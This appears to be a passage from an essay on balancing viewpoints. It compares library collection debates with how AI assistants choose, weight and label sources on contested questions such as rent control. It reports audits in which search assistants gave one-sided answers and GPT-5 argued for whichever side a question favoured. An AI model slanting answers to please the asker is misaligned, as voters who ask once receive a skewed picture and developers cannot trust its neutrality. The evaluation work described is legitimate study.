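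Both conclusions need adjusting because there were more pro-choice titles to hold. The average pro-choice book had about 105 holdings and the average pro-life book about 49, a ratio of roughly two to one. In the religious-affiliated libraries, the average pro-life book had roughly twice as many holdings as the average pro-choice book, although 37 holdings are too few to say much.

*Commentaries on Collection Bias* (1995), printed in the same issue of the journal, contains replies by Pankake, Wittenborg and Carpenter, who all doubted that the counts proved bias. Pankake noted that about 450 books on abortion were in print, and that there was no evidence these eight were the most important. Only four of them had appeared in a standard digest of book reviews within two years of publication, so many librarians may never have heard of the others. Wittenborg found about 600 catalogue records under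 "pro-life movement" and just under 200 under "pro-choice movement", and suggested that libraries might own plenty of other pro-life books. But if there were three times as many to choose from, a library that bought in proportion should have had more of them.

Carpenter rejected the idea that balance means equal numbers, but he accepted that libraries often underrepresent conservative views. He blamed this partly on review journals, which did not adequately cover conservative publishers. Reviews seem to matter, since Judith Serebnick had earlier found that significantly more libraries owned books with more reviews. A librarian with no opinion on abortion could therefore build a lopsided collection by trusting the reviews. This is the same as Drabinski's argument, except that the people left out are religious conservatives.

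Librarians also have blind spots. In *Bias in Readers' Advisory Services*, Tarulli describes a colleague who had to compile weekly news articles for the community. The colleague was a self-described strong left-winger and had to ask other librarians for conservative sources because none came to mind. The readers still got one side, though this is not censorship by Asheim's test, because nobody was looking for reasons to reject anything.

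Serebnick and Quinn (1995), in *Measuring Diversity of Opinion in Public Library Collections*, used a more thorough method to study collections on abortion, capital punishment, arms control and euthanasia. They scored each public library for diversity of opinion and used regression, which separates the effects of several factors, to model what influenced the score. They also examined which books publishers had issued and reviewers had covered. This addresses much of the criticism of Harmeyer because it can separate a library's choices from the earlier choices of publishers and reviewers, but it can't determine what score a library ought to have.

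More recent work on diversity has mostly focused on authors' backgrounds instead of their books' arguments. Background is a poor guide to opinion, since two economists who grew up on the same street can disagree about rent control. One exception is a 2022 study in which the education researcher Kirsten Slungaard Mumma compared the catalogues of several thousand American public schools. Schools in conservative areas held fewer of the books she examined on race and on gay and transgender subjects, and more Christian fiction. Like those of Harmeyer's religious-affiliated libraries, their collections tended to match the surrounding community.

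### What each position would require of an assistant

An assistant can search much of what people have published without buying it or finding room for it. Paywalls and publishers' blocks still keep some sources out, but an assistant can rarely say, as a librarian often honestly can, that it couldn't afford a book. An answer still has room for only a few sources, so how much weight each view should get is a separate question. The camps disagree about which sources the assistant should look for and which it may refuse to retrieve.

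Asheim's test would apply mainly to lists of blocked sites. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* (2002), Pinnell-Stevens used it to condemn the filters some libraries had installed on public computers. Filters exist to keep people away from certain pages, not to find good ones, and the libraries could not review the lists because the makers kept them secret. A developer that secretly blocked a tenants' union website would be open to both objections. To count as a selector, it would need a reason based on the pages themselves, such as invented figures, and would have to block a landlords' site with the same fault. It would also have to publish the list so that others could check it.

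Berninghausen and LaRue would want the assistant to search equally hard for each side and to find any lawful source that someone asks for, even if the developer dislikes it. They would also want it to leave the developer's opinion of rent control out of the answer.

Their critics would object that equal effort produces unequal results when the search ranking already favours well-known publishers. They would want the assistant to look past the first results for tenants' newsletters and community papers in other languages. If Harmeyer's figures are any guide, it should also look for small religious publishers. But it is hard to decide who is missing from the top results. R. David Lankes, who spoke on Bourg's side in 2018, relied on librarians knowing their own communities, and a developer with users in a hundred countries doesn't have that knowledge.

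Some critics would go further. A scholar named Lawrence holds that librarians may recommend diverse books even to readers who dislike them, according to *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar*, an essay that objects to this view. A reader at a reference desk can ignore the recommendation and take a different book. But a user would probably never know if an AI assistant had added sources to an answer for the user's own good, so the assistant would at least have to say which ones it had added and why.

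Dudley's pluralism would rule that out if the aim was to change the user's values. The assistant would find the strongest sources for people who put sitting tenants first and for people who put newcomers first, and leave the choice to the voter. It would also need an open procedure for people who think it has left their side out. A company whose users disagree about nearly everything can defend this more easily than adopting one side's idea of justice.

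Swan would have the assistant find a denial tract for anyone who asked to see it, while Peattie might let it decline. Neither view requires the assistant to cite the tract as evidence about the war. The same distinction may apply to a leaflet claiming that rent control has never reduced the number of apartments in any city. The assistant should show the voter the leaflet if he asks what the campaigners are handing out, but cite the studies if he asks what happened to the housing supply.

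## How much weight each view gets in a short answer

A library of ten thousand books can include one that claims rent control has never reduced the housing supply anywhere, and few readers will form their view of the subject from it. If an AI assistant cites the same book among five sources, that claim gets a fifth of the citations. In an answer with two citations, which was ChatGPT's average in Chen and Koudas's tests, the claim gets half.

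A rule for stocking library shelves doesn't apply directly to short answers. A library reader can skip the books he doesn't want, but a voter reads the whole of a short answer, so every sentence on one view takes the place of a sentence on another. Unlike a librarian stocking shelves, an assistant also gives weight to a view by putting it first, or by writing that economists "found" something rather than that they "claim" it.

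### Four rules for dividing the space

The simplest rule is equal space, which gives each side the same number of sentences and sources. It suits questions of value with two recognizable sides. UCLA Anderson Review describes rent control as a "devil's trade-off" between protecting current tenants and making future rents more affordable, and an assistant could reasonably give each of those aims a paragraph. Equal space fails on settled questions, where it creates false balance by making two views look equally supported when the evidence favours one. It also depends on how the assistant counts the sides. Rent control supporters who would exempt new buildings and those who would cap every rent could count as one side or two, and splitting them doubles their space.

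Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view uses due weight instead. Editors represent the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, and a view that almost nobody holds may get no mention outside an article about it. This suits open questions of fact with a large literature. However, a short answer has less room than an encyclopedia article to show those proportions. With five citations, a view needs about 10% support before one citation is closer to its fair share than none. With two citations, it needs 25%. Econlib's *The Consensus on Price Controls* describes a poll in which 10 of 43 economists agreed that price controls like those of the 1970s could reduce American inflation. That is 23%, so a two-citation answer would leave their view out.

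An assistant can also report the weight of evidence by saying where the experts stand, instead of showing it through the space each view gets. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed this for journalists in 2005, and the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR later adopted similar guidance. This approach suits settled questions and takes very little room. For example, "Twelve of 16 studies found that rent control reduced the supply of housing" is one sentence and needs one citation. The approach fails when nobody has counted the studies, or when the count is for a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

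The fourth rule is to represent each side with its own best source. For the case against rent control, an assistant might choose Pinto and Peter (2026), a short paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. It lists findings on lost supply, lower quality and homelessness. For the case in favour, the assistant might choose *National Rent Control* from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts. It proposes a national cap on rent increases of 3% a year or a lower figure tied to local inflation. This rule suits questions of value and helps people who want to understand a disagreement.

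Citing the best advocate for each side has two weaknesses. Readers can't tell from a pair of advocates which one has more evidence, so on a question of fact the rule has the same fault as giving each side equal space. The assistant also has to decide which source is a side's best, and a weak choice can damage that side more than leaving it out. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support, which would also be a good test for the choice of source.

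A question about rent control needs more than one of these rules because it mixes fact and value. An assistant could report the weight of evidence on rents and supply in two sentences, then use the best source from each side on whose interests should come first.

### Experiments on false balance

Reading one comment from each side can mislead people about how much experts agree, even when they also see the correct figures. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using real votes and comments from the University of Chicago's panel of economists. About 400 Americans each read one economic statement and saw what percentage of the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy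 rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side.

People who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, but almost only on the two statements where the experts did agree. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on those statements to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. The comments' effect was modest, but everyone had the exact percentages on the same screen, which made any effect hard to find.

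Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. The effect was largest in the one that made people rate each review excerpt, and so read it properly. A user may likewise pay more attention to two vivid arguments in an assistant's answer than to a percentage in the first line. Northwestern University (2022) reports a later study of climate coverage, which found that giving both sides a hearing, a familiar ideal in newsrooms, can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

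Learning what experts think can change people's opinions. In *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, Müller and Gsottbauer (2021) surveyed about 4,000 Germans and gave some of them one fact about rent control. Learning that economists oppose it lowered support by about 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for a finding about lost housing supply and 0.26 for one about higher rents. Three weeks later, the effects persisted only among people who had trusted the information.

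That survey's sentence about economists was also inaccurate. Participants read that more than 80% of the economists polled "oppose rent control", which overstates the findings of the 2012 poll in the same way Fortune did. Reporting the weight of evidence seems to be the most powerful of the four rules, so an assistant that uses it has to state exactly what the experts voted on.

On a settled point, the assistant should say how many experts hold each view, without adding a quotation from each side. If it also presents the arguments, it could cite sources in rough proportion to those numbers, say four for the majority view and one for the minority. Koehler suggested testing whether proportional comments would correct the false impression of how divided experts are, but did not run that test.

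### How one-sided the answers are

Assistants often make the opposite mistake and leave one side out. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested search assistants with 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public controversies. Each question leaned toward one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model then labeled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. The table gives the results as of August 27, 2025. Deep research is a mode in which the assistant searches for longer and writes a report.

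| System | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper mode | 94.8% |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions, nearly always in very confident language. Deep research answers sounded more cautious, but most still left out one side. When the researchers asked GPT-5 why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not, it argued for whichever side the question favoured.

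These percentages are hard to interpret. Someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels is asking for reasons, and an assistant that gives them has arguably answered the question. The formula also counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided. This may have raised Copilot's figure, since only 13% of its statements were relevant to the question.

The audit can detect that a view is missing, but not that it has too much or too little weight. An answer with nineteen statements for rent control and one against would pass, and so would an answer that gave a fringe theory half the space. The audit is still useful for the request for "evidence that rent control fails", because the answer could pass by including one sentence about what it leaves out.

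### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes a test with about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The model GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

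- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate views
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. One-sided coverage was among the three most common forms of bias. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones.

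OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimate covers all answers and most aren't about politics. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test of six models using 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it refused.

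| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model that writes a strong one-sided case for whoever asks can do well in the first column and poorly in the second. Such cases may suit two students preparing for a debate, but a voter who sends only one of the two requests will see only one side.

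The obvious objection is that both companies graded themselves, since they wrote the questions, defined bias and used their own models as graders. Anthropic can answer this better because it published its questions and grading instructions, and its own models did not come first. It also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with only 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But two models may agree because they learned from similar text, in which case both could miss the same bias.

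The graders also differed about what even-handedness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most about Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was helpful and neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked. The setup may also have favoured Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models with their standard instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

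The main problem is how even-handedness is defined, which an outside grader would not solve. Anthropic's test rewards a model for giving both sides a similar "strength of evidence". This is reasonable for a question about whose interests matter most. But the evidence on whether rent control has increased the supply of housing is unequal, and a model would have to hide that to look even-handed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured which sources its models cite. OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources.

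Independent tests are scarcer. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. This avoids self-grading, and the agreement between parties is fairly strong evidence about how the answers come across. But people can judge only what they see, so they may notice a loaded phrase and miss a study the assistant left out. Grossman and colleagues' newer count of answers that open by taking a side has the same limit. No published test yet compares the balance of an assistant's citations with the balance of expert opinion.

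### Measuring the distance from a reference

Such a comparison needs a reference distribution, meaning the share that each position ought to have. For each position, an evaluator subtracts its share in the reference from its share of the citations, ignores the minus signs, adds up the differences and halves the total:

D = ½ Σ |cᵢ − rᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the share of citations for position i, and rᵢ is its share in the reference. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the answer cites only positions that the reference doesn't contain. The distance is the share of citations that would have to move to a different position to match the reference. Without the halving, each misplaced citation would count twice, once for the position that has too many and once for the one that has too few.

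The 2012 Chicago poll is an obvious reference for the factual part of the rent control debate, but people report its results differently. *81% of economists agree that rent controls are bad policy*, from the Minnesota free-market group American Experiment, and *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually*, from the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, both report that 81% disagreed that rent limits had helped. Fortune reported that 2% agreed. PolicyEd reports that 95% disagreed (52% of them strongly) and 1% agreed.

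Both sets of figures are probably right. The Clark Center's page lists 41 economists, three of whom did not answer. The 81% and 2% match 33 economists against and one in favour, out of all 41. Without the three who didn't answer, a simple headcount gives 87% against, 11% uncertain or without an opinion, and 3% in favour. PolicyEd's figures appear to come from the Center's other tally, which weights each vote by the economist's confidence and gives 95%, 4% and 1%.

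Suppose an assistant cites five sources on whether rent control has improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. Three find that it has not, one is mixed and one finds that it has. These shares of 60%, 20% and 20% differ from the weighted poll by 35, 16 and 19 points. The differences add up to 70 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.35. The table shows this answer and some others.

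| Citations against / mixed / in favour | Distance from headcount | Distance from weighted poll |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 / 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 4 / 1 / 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 / 0 / 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 / 1 / 2 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The best answer includes a mixed source under the headcount but cites only opponents under the weighted poll. It cites no supporters in either case, because one citation in five would far exceed their 1% or 3% share. An evaluator should therefore ask the question many times and apply the measure to all the citations together. Even then, an assistant could match the reference overall while sending most users only opponents and a few users only supporters, so the evaluator would also need to look at individual answers.

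Someone also has to decide which position each citation supports. The Current Affairs essay defends rent control, but if an assistant cites it for the 81% figure, the citation should count against rent control.

Later polls give somewhat different reference points. In 2024 the Clark Center asked whether a national 5% cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off, and reported that 74% disagreed, 16% were uncertain and 2% agreed, which leaves 8% unexplained. The Clark Center's undated page *Housing in New York* lists votes on whether a four-year freeze of stabilized rents would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of the 41 economists who answered, 32 disagreed, 6 were uncertain and 3 agreed. Weighting the answers by confidence raises the share who disagreed from 78% to 87%.

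The answer with three opponents, one mixed source and one supporter has a distance of 0.18 from that headcount, instead of 0.27. Its distance from Kholodilin's count of studies on housing supply (12 found a fall, 3 no effect and 1 a rise) is 0.15. Each of these references covers a slightly different question, so the evaluator has to choose one that matches the claim in the answer. For example, two economists in the New York poll, Pinelopi Goldberg and Michael Greenstone, would count as critics of the freeze on one question but not on the other. Both doubted that a freeze would improve availability, but disagreed that it would substantially deter private investment.

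One could also object to relying on this panel at all, because its members' politics may differ from the public's. Mason argued this in *Economists*, a 2012 blog post about the panel, and pointed to its members' support for school vouchers. This is a reason to check the panel against the studies, as Kholodilin's count allows. The panel and the studies broadly agree on housing supply, so the objection is weak there. It is much stronger when someone uses the panel to decide what is fair.

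### Why values have no reference distribution

An evaluator might try using an opinion poll as the reference for the value part. In a 2015 survey that Müller and Gsottbauer cite, 81% of about 3,500 Germans considered their country's rent control at least "rather good", and 8% opposed it. Coincidentally, 81% of American economists thought rent limits had not helped. Measured against the German survey, the answer with three opponents and one supporter would have a distance of 0.61, and an answer citing only supporters would have a distance of 0.19.

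However, the German figure doesn't show that supporters deserve 81% of the citations. A majority preference for putting sitting tenants first shows what most people want, but the minority may still have the better argument. It isn't evidence in the way that expert agreement on a fact is, because experts have studied the fact and could have found otherwise. Economists' votes can't decide how to divide the citations either, because economics doesn't settle how much newcomers should count. Müller and Gsottbauer found that views about fairness were among the main drivers of support for rent control, and estimates of housing supply can't resolve disagreements about fairness.

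It is also unclear whose opinions a poll should include. Opponents of rent control say it harms people who would move to the city if they could find a flat, but a poll of the city's residents leaves those people out. A national poll would include some of them, but also millions of people whom the law would never affect. Landlords would be a small minority in either poll.

Whoever chooses the reference decides what counts as bias. A developer that used the economists' poll for the whole question could cite almost only opponents and call the result neutral. A tenants' union could use the German survey to do the reverse. Governments also have an interest in this choice. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that President Trump's "Woke AI" order requires companies that do business with the US government to provide politically unbiased chatbots. But the order's definition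 of bias favours the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programmes. A company could then lower its measured bias by agreeing with the current government, and would have to adjust its chatbot again when a new government took different positions.

An evaluator should therefore use the distance only for questions of fact, and publish the score with the reference, the reference's date and exact wording, and how uncertain people were counted. For the part about values, it is enough to check whether the answer gives the case for sitting tenants and the case for newcomers, each with a source that its supporters would accept. A landlord and a tenant could agree on the result without agreeing on how many citations each side deserves.

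## Describing sources and the limits of interpretation

An assistant that presents opposing views also has to say what each source is. It usually has room for only a few words, such as "a conservative think tank" or "a tenants' group". Those words matter because users seldom open the source, so for many of them the description is all they will know about it. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to question an AI assistant about a disputed topic, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. Four groups saw the assistant's sources in different layouts, and a fifth saw none. Over at least four exchanges, people clicked on a source 0.32 to 0.85 times on average, depending on the layout. Most never opened one, although they had instructions to use credible information.

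Librarians have a rule against labeling sources to put readers off. On medical questions, another rule limits how far they explain what a source means. AI assistants regularly break both rules, sometimes with good reason.

### ALA's rule on labels

In 1944 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which looked for communists in American public life, put Consumers Union, the publisher of the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, on a list of subversive organizations. The University of Illinois Library's *Nothing Could Have Astonished Me More* recounts that Ohio schools briefly banned the magazine from classrooms when the Better Business Bureaus drew attention to the list in 1951. Nobody had substantiated the accusation, and it had no bearing on whether the magazine's tests were accurate.

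ALA adopted its first statement on labels in July of that year. Ralph Ulveling, a former ALA president who ran Detroit's public library, challenged it at the annual conference. *Segregating Propaganda in American Libraries* (Robbins, 1993) reports that Ulveling wanted libraries to move propaganda into their reference collections. ALA kept its rule, and an older version of its *Statement on Labelling* describes labelling as "a censor's tool".

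The current version of the American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems* dates from May 29, 2025. It allows labels that help people find things, such as a coloured dot on reference books, a "mystery" sticker or a call number, which readers can use or ignore. It opposes prejudicial labels, which it defines as those "used to try to influence opinions or behaviors and restrict access". Such labels may rest on a value judgment about a work's content, language or themes, or about its creator's background or views. Even a well-meant label can have this effect.

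An accurate label can also break the rule. The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, last updated in 2019, rules out writing "contains mild violence" in a graphic novel's catalogue record, because the note assumes that everyone in the community objects to the same things. It also rules out marking Christian fiction with a cross, especially when other religious fiction has no mark. The sticker is accurate, but putting it on only one religion's books suggests that the library prefers them.

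The American Library Association's 2025 definition of prejudicial labels fits AI assistants a little better than the previous one because it explicitly mentions influencing opinions. The earlier definition described these labels as "designed to restrict access", although the association also opposed attempts to prejudice readers' attitudes. An assistant that calls a report "fringe" doesn't stop anyone from reading it, but it may well put them off.

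ALA is less consistent about ratings. Its Q&A tells libraries not to add film or game ratings to catalogue records, while the 2025 policy discourages this but tolerates it if the record makes clear whose rating it is. Both let librarians answer questions about ratings, and the policy also lets them direct readers to reviews. So ALA accepts that readers may hear that a book is bad, but objects to the library saying so itself or passing on a judgment without saying whose it is.

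### The words assistants attach to sources

The ALA wrote this rule for shelves and catalogues, where labels are in place before anyone asks a question. An assistant's answer is closer to a conversation at the reference desk, where RUSA expects staff to help people judge a source's bias, so it would be wrong to forbid assistants from describing a source's politics or owner. The rule still helps sort the phrases they use. The facts in the last column are invented for illustration.

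| Phrase | Problem | More useful description |
|---|---|---|
| "Conservative think tank" | None, if the answer also gives the politics of sources on the other side | "A think tank that campaigns against rent control" |
| "State-controlled" | Doesn't separate owning an outlet from deciding what it publishes | "Owned by the government, which appoints its editor" |
| "Widely discredited" | Names nobody who rejected the work | "Two later studies reanalysed the data and found no effect" |
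| "Unreliable outlet" | Hides who rated it and why | "NewsGuard rates it 45 out of 100, partly because it rarely corrects errors" |

Calling a source "state-controlled" requires judgment, because many governments fund broadcasters that remain editorially independent. In April 2023 Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a label it had previously used for state outlets such as China's. Twitter dropped all such labels soon afterwards. Describing who funds NPR and who appoints its editors would have left less room for interpretation.

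"Widely discredited" is the worst of the four because the user can't check it. The assistant can instead name who refuted the work in about as many words, and it shouldn't use the phrase if it doesn't know.

NewsGuard, the company in the last row, employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. A score of 60 or more counts as reliable. By 2022, more than 750 libraries, including Chicago's, were offering its browser extension free to their readers. This is in tension with ALA's policy against endorsing ratings, though a library can reply that readers choose whether to install it. An assistant could make a similar defense for quoting a NewsGuard score with attribution, but not for using the scores as a secret blocklist that excludes every site below 60.

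### Why a funder matters, and why naming only one is unfair

A source's interests matter to both experts and the public. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, described the findings of economics papers to economists and members of the public, then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust in the findings fell by 28% on average. According to Chicago Booth, it fell by about a third among the public and by 25% among leading economists.

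The reaction is partly justified. Barrios and colleagues combined earlier reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were about 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was very large for observational studies and much smaller for randomized trials. In economics, papers by central banks report larger benefits from the banks' bond-buying than outside papers do. A voter who reads a landlord-funded study of rent control needs to know who paid for it.

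However, readers can also use a description as a substitute for thinking about what the source says. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, randomly changing the name attached to each one. They used 15 quotations and names from different ideological camps, as they explained in Evonomics, an economics website. The economists' agreement depended strongly on whose name they saw. If names influence how professionals judge statements in their own field, a voter who sees a source described as a "landlord lobby" is unlikely to consider its claims with an open mind.

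Labelling only some sources also misleads readers, who treat the absence of a label as a good sign. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on this "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others more credible, even after someone has explained the labelling policy to readers. An answer that describes the landlords' association as "industry-funded" but calls the tenants' union's publication simply "a report" therefore lowers trust in the landlords' figures and raises trust in the tenants'.

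The same applies to sources that seem neutral. Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts of interest in 39% of the papers that the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, published from 2019 to 2023. Their definition was broad and included reliance on data that an interested organization controlled. Still, an assistant that always mentions who funds a pressure group but never who funded a journal article implies that the article has no ties to interested parties.

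The fair rule is to give the same kinds of facts about every source in an answer, and to choose facts that bear on the claim. Results from Barrios and colleagues suggest that control over the research matters more than the size of a consulting fee. Trust fell by 37% for a fee of $10,000 and by 44% for $1 million. When a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52%, but it rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. Describing a study as "funded by landlords, who could review the results before publication" is therefore fairer than calling it "industry-funded", because the shorter label would also cover a researcher who took the money and kept her independence.

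### Experiments on source labels

It is less clear that labels change what people believe online. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) report the best field test in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In summer 2020, they paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's extension, which puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red one beside unreliable ones. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After about three weeks, the labels had not measurably changed which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false stories about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

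This result doesn't show that people ignore a red shield when they see one, because more than 65% of the participants had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment, and the median person spent only seconds a day on Google's results pages. Among the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable news, the average reliability of what they read rose by 5.4% during the test and 8.6% in the two weeks after it. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so it is little more than a reason for further study.

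A label's design affects whether it works. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested the small grey "state-affiliated media" tag Twitter used in 2022. The tag had no effect on 2,555 Americans' belief in false claims, probably because few noticed it. Only 15% to 31%, depending on the version, correctly remembered which label they had seen. A larger blue label saying that fact-checkers had found the claim false did lower belief, from 1.92 to 1.73 on a four-point scale. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) similarly found that labels on videos from the Russian channel RT worked only when they were too prominent to miss.

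When people do notice a label, their reaction depends on what they already think of the category. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, a study of Facebook, found that the "state-controlled media" label reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages but might increase it for a well-liked country such as Canada. After Facebook introduced the label, sharing of labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%, according to Engadget's *Facebook's 'state-controlled media' labels appear to reduce engagement*. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it is consistent with the experiments. The label "conservative think tank" probably also makes some readers trust a source less and others trust it more.

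Labeling a comment as human-written can also make people trust it more. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave comments an average trust score of 3.69 when they were labeled as written by a human, 2.88 when they were labeled as written by an AI, and 2.71 when they had no label.

There is little research on labels inside AI answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots. Each chatbot could use fact-checking sites and either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, but not both. Each citation had a blue or red badge showing the outlet's politics. The chatbots were usually correct, and people usually moved towards the correct answer, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own.

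People also followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Everyone saw the badges, so the experiment can't show what difference they made. Trust might have fallen further without them, but they evidently didn't make people cautious enough to resist a wrong verdict.

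The most useful result for an assistant is probably Betzer and colleagues' finding that telling people a particular claim was false worked better than telling them who owned the outlet. If the landlords' association has miscounted the city's building permits, the assistant should say so and give the correct number, rather than rely on the label "industry group" to make the voter suspicious.

### Where health librarians stop

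A librarian who corrects a building count is still describing a source. Telling someone what the source means for his own life goes further, and librarians have a firm rule against doing that on medical questions. The Reference and User Services Association's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) ask staff to find relevant, credible and authoritative sources, teach people to use them and, when necessary, help people judge them for bias and reliability. But staff should "at no time" interpret diagnoses or treatments, or make recommendations about them. They also shouldn't recommend a particular doctor or hospital.

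Suppose a woman brings a blood test result and some pages she has printed to the desk. The librarian can find a page that explains what the test measures and point out that a supplement company wrote one of the printed pages. The librarian can't tell her whether her result is worrying.

The main reason for limiting interpretation is that librarians are not health professionals, and they can't learn from a reference book what a doctor would learn from an examination. *The Consumer Health Reference Interview and Ethical Issues*, a guide for medical librarians, adds that staff may be afraid of giving a wrong answer. Liability is probably another reason. RUSA wants a disclaimer on health handouts, and it quotes a medical librarians' group saying that a librarian "cannot be held responsible" for the accuracy of everything in the collection. The guidelines also aim to support people's own "informed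 health care decisions", which a librarian could easily sway by telling a frightened person what she would do in their place.

A librarian still should not hide bad news. When someone asks about a disease that is usually fatal, withholding the prognosis is a form of censorship, according to the guide for medical librarians. The librarian should provide the information, stress that every case is different and suggest discussing it with a doctor.

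### Pointing to sources or explaining them

Assistants routinely interpret information for users. They usually explain a blood test result when someone types one in, and they summarize studies on rent control for people who haven't read them. The health rule would prohibit much of this.

The best argument for letting assistants interpret sources is that pointing to a source doesn't help people who can't understand it. Most medical literature and most research on rent control are technical. A voter who receives a review full of regression tables may give up or read only the abstract. RUSA tells librarians to consider reading level, but an easier source that answers the voter's question may not exist. The rule against interpretation is hardest on people who have no doctor or economist in the family to explain the paper.

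Telling people to look for themselves can also mislead them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched online to check a false article could become more inclined to believe it. A librarian who says "look it up and decide for yourself" respects the reader's judgment, but she may leave him worse informed than if she had told him what the evidence shows.

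The competence argument is also weaker for an assistant than for a librarian. A current model can follow a medical trial or an econometric study that most librarians couldn't. But it hasn't examined the patient, and it may lack the details to tell whether the voter's flat would fall under the new law. An assistant can therefore often explain a study competently, but much less often say what it means for one person.

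People may also trust an assistant's explanation too readily. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by people, even when both were labelled "AI" (average scores of 3.78 and 3.56). A closing line saying that an answer isn't medical advice may do as little as Twitter's grey tag.

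An assistant that interprets sources must show them so that anyone can check the interpretation, but this protects its readers less than it protects a newspaper's. When a newspaper misreads a study, one reader who looks it up can write in, and the newspaper can correct the article for everyone. An assistant's answer goes to one person, who probably won't open the cited source, and the next person may get a different answer.

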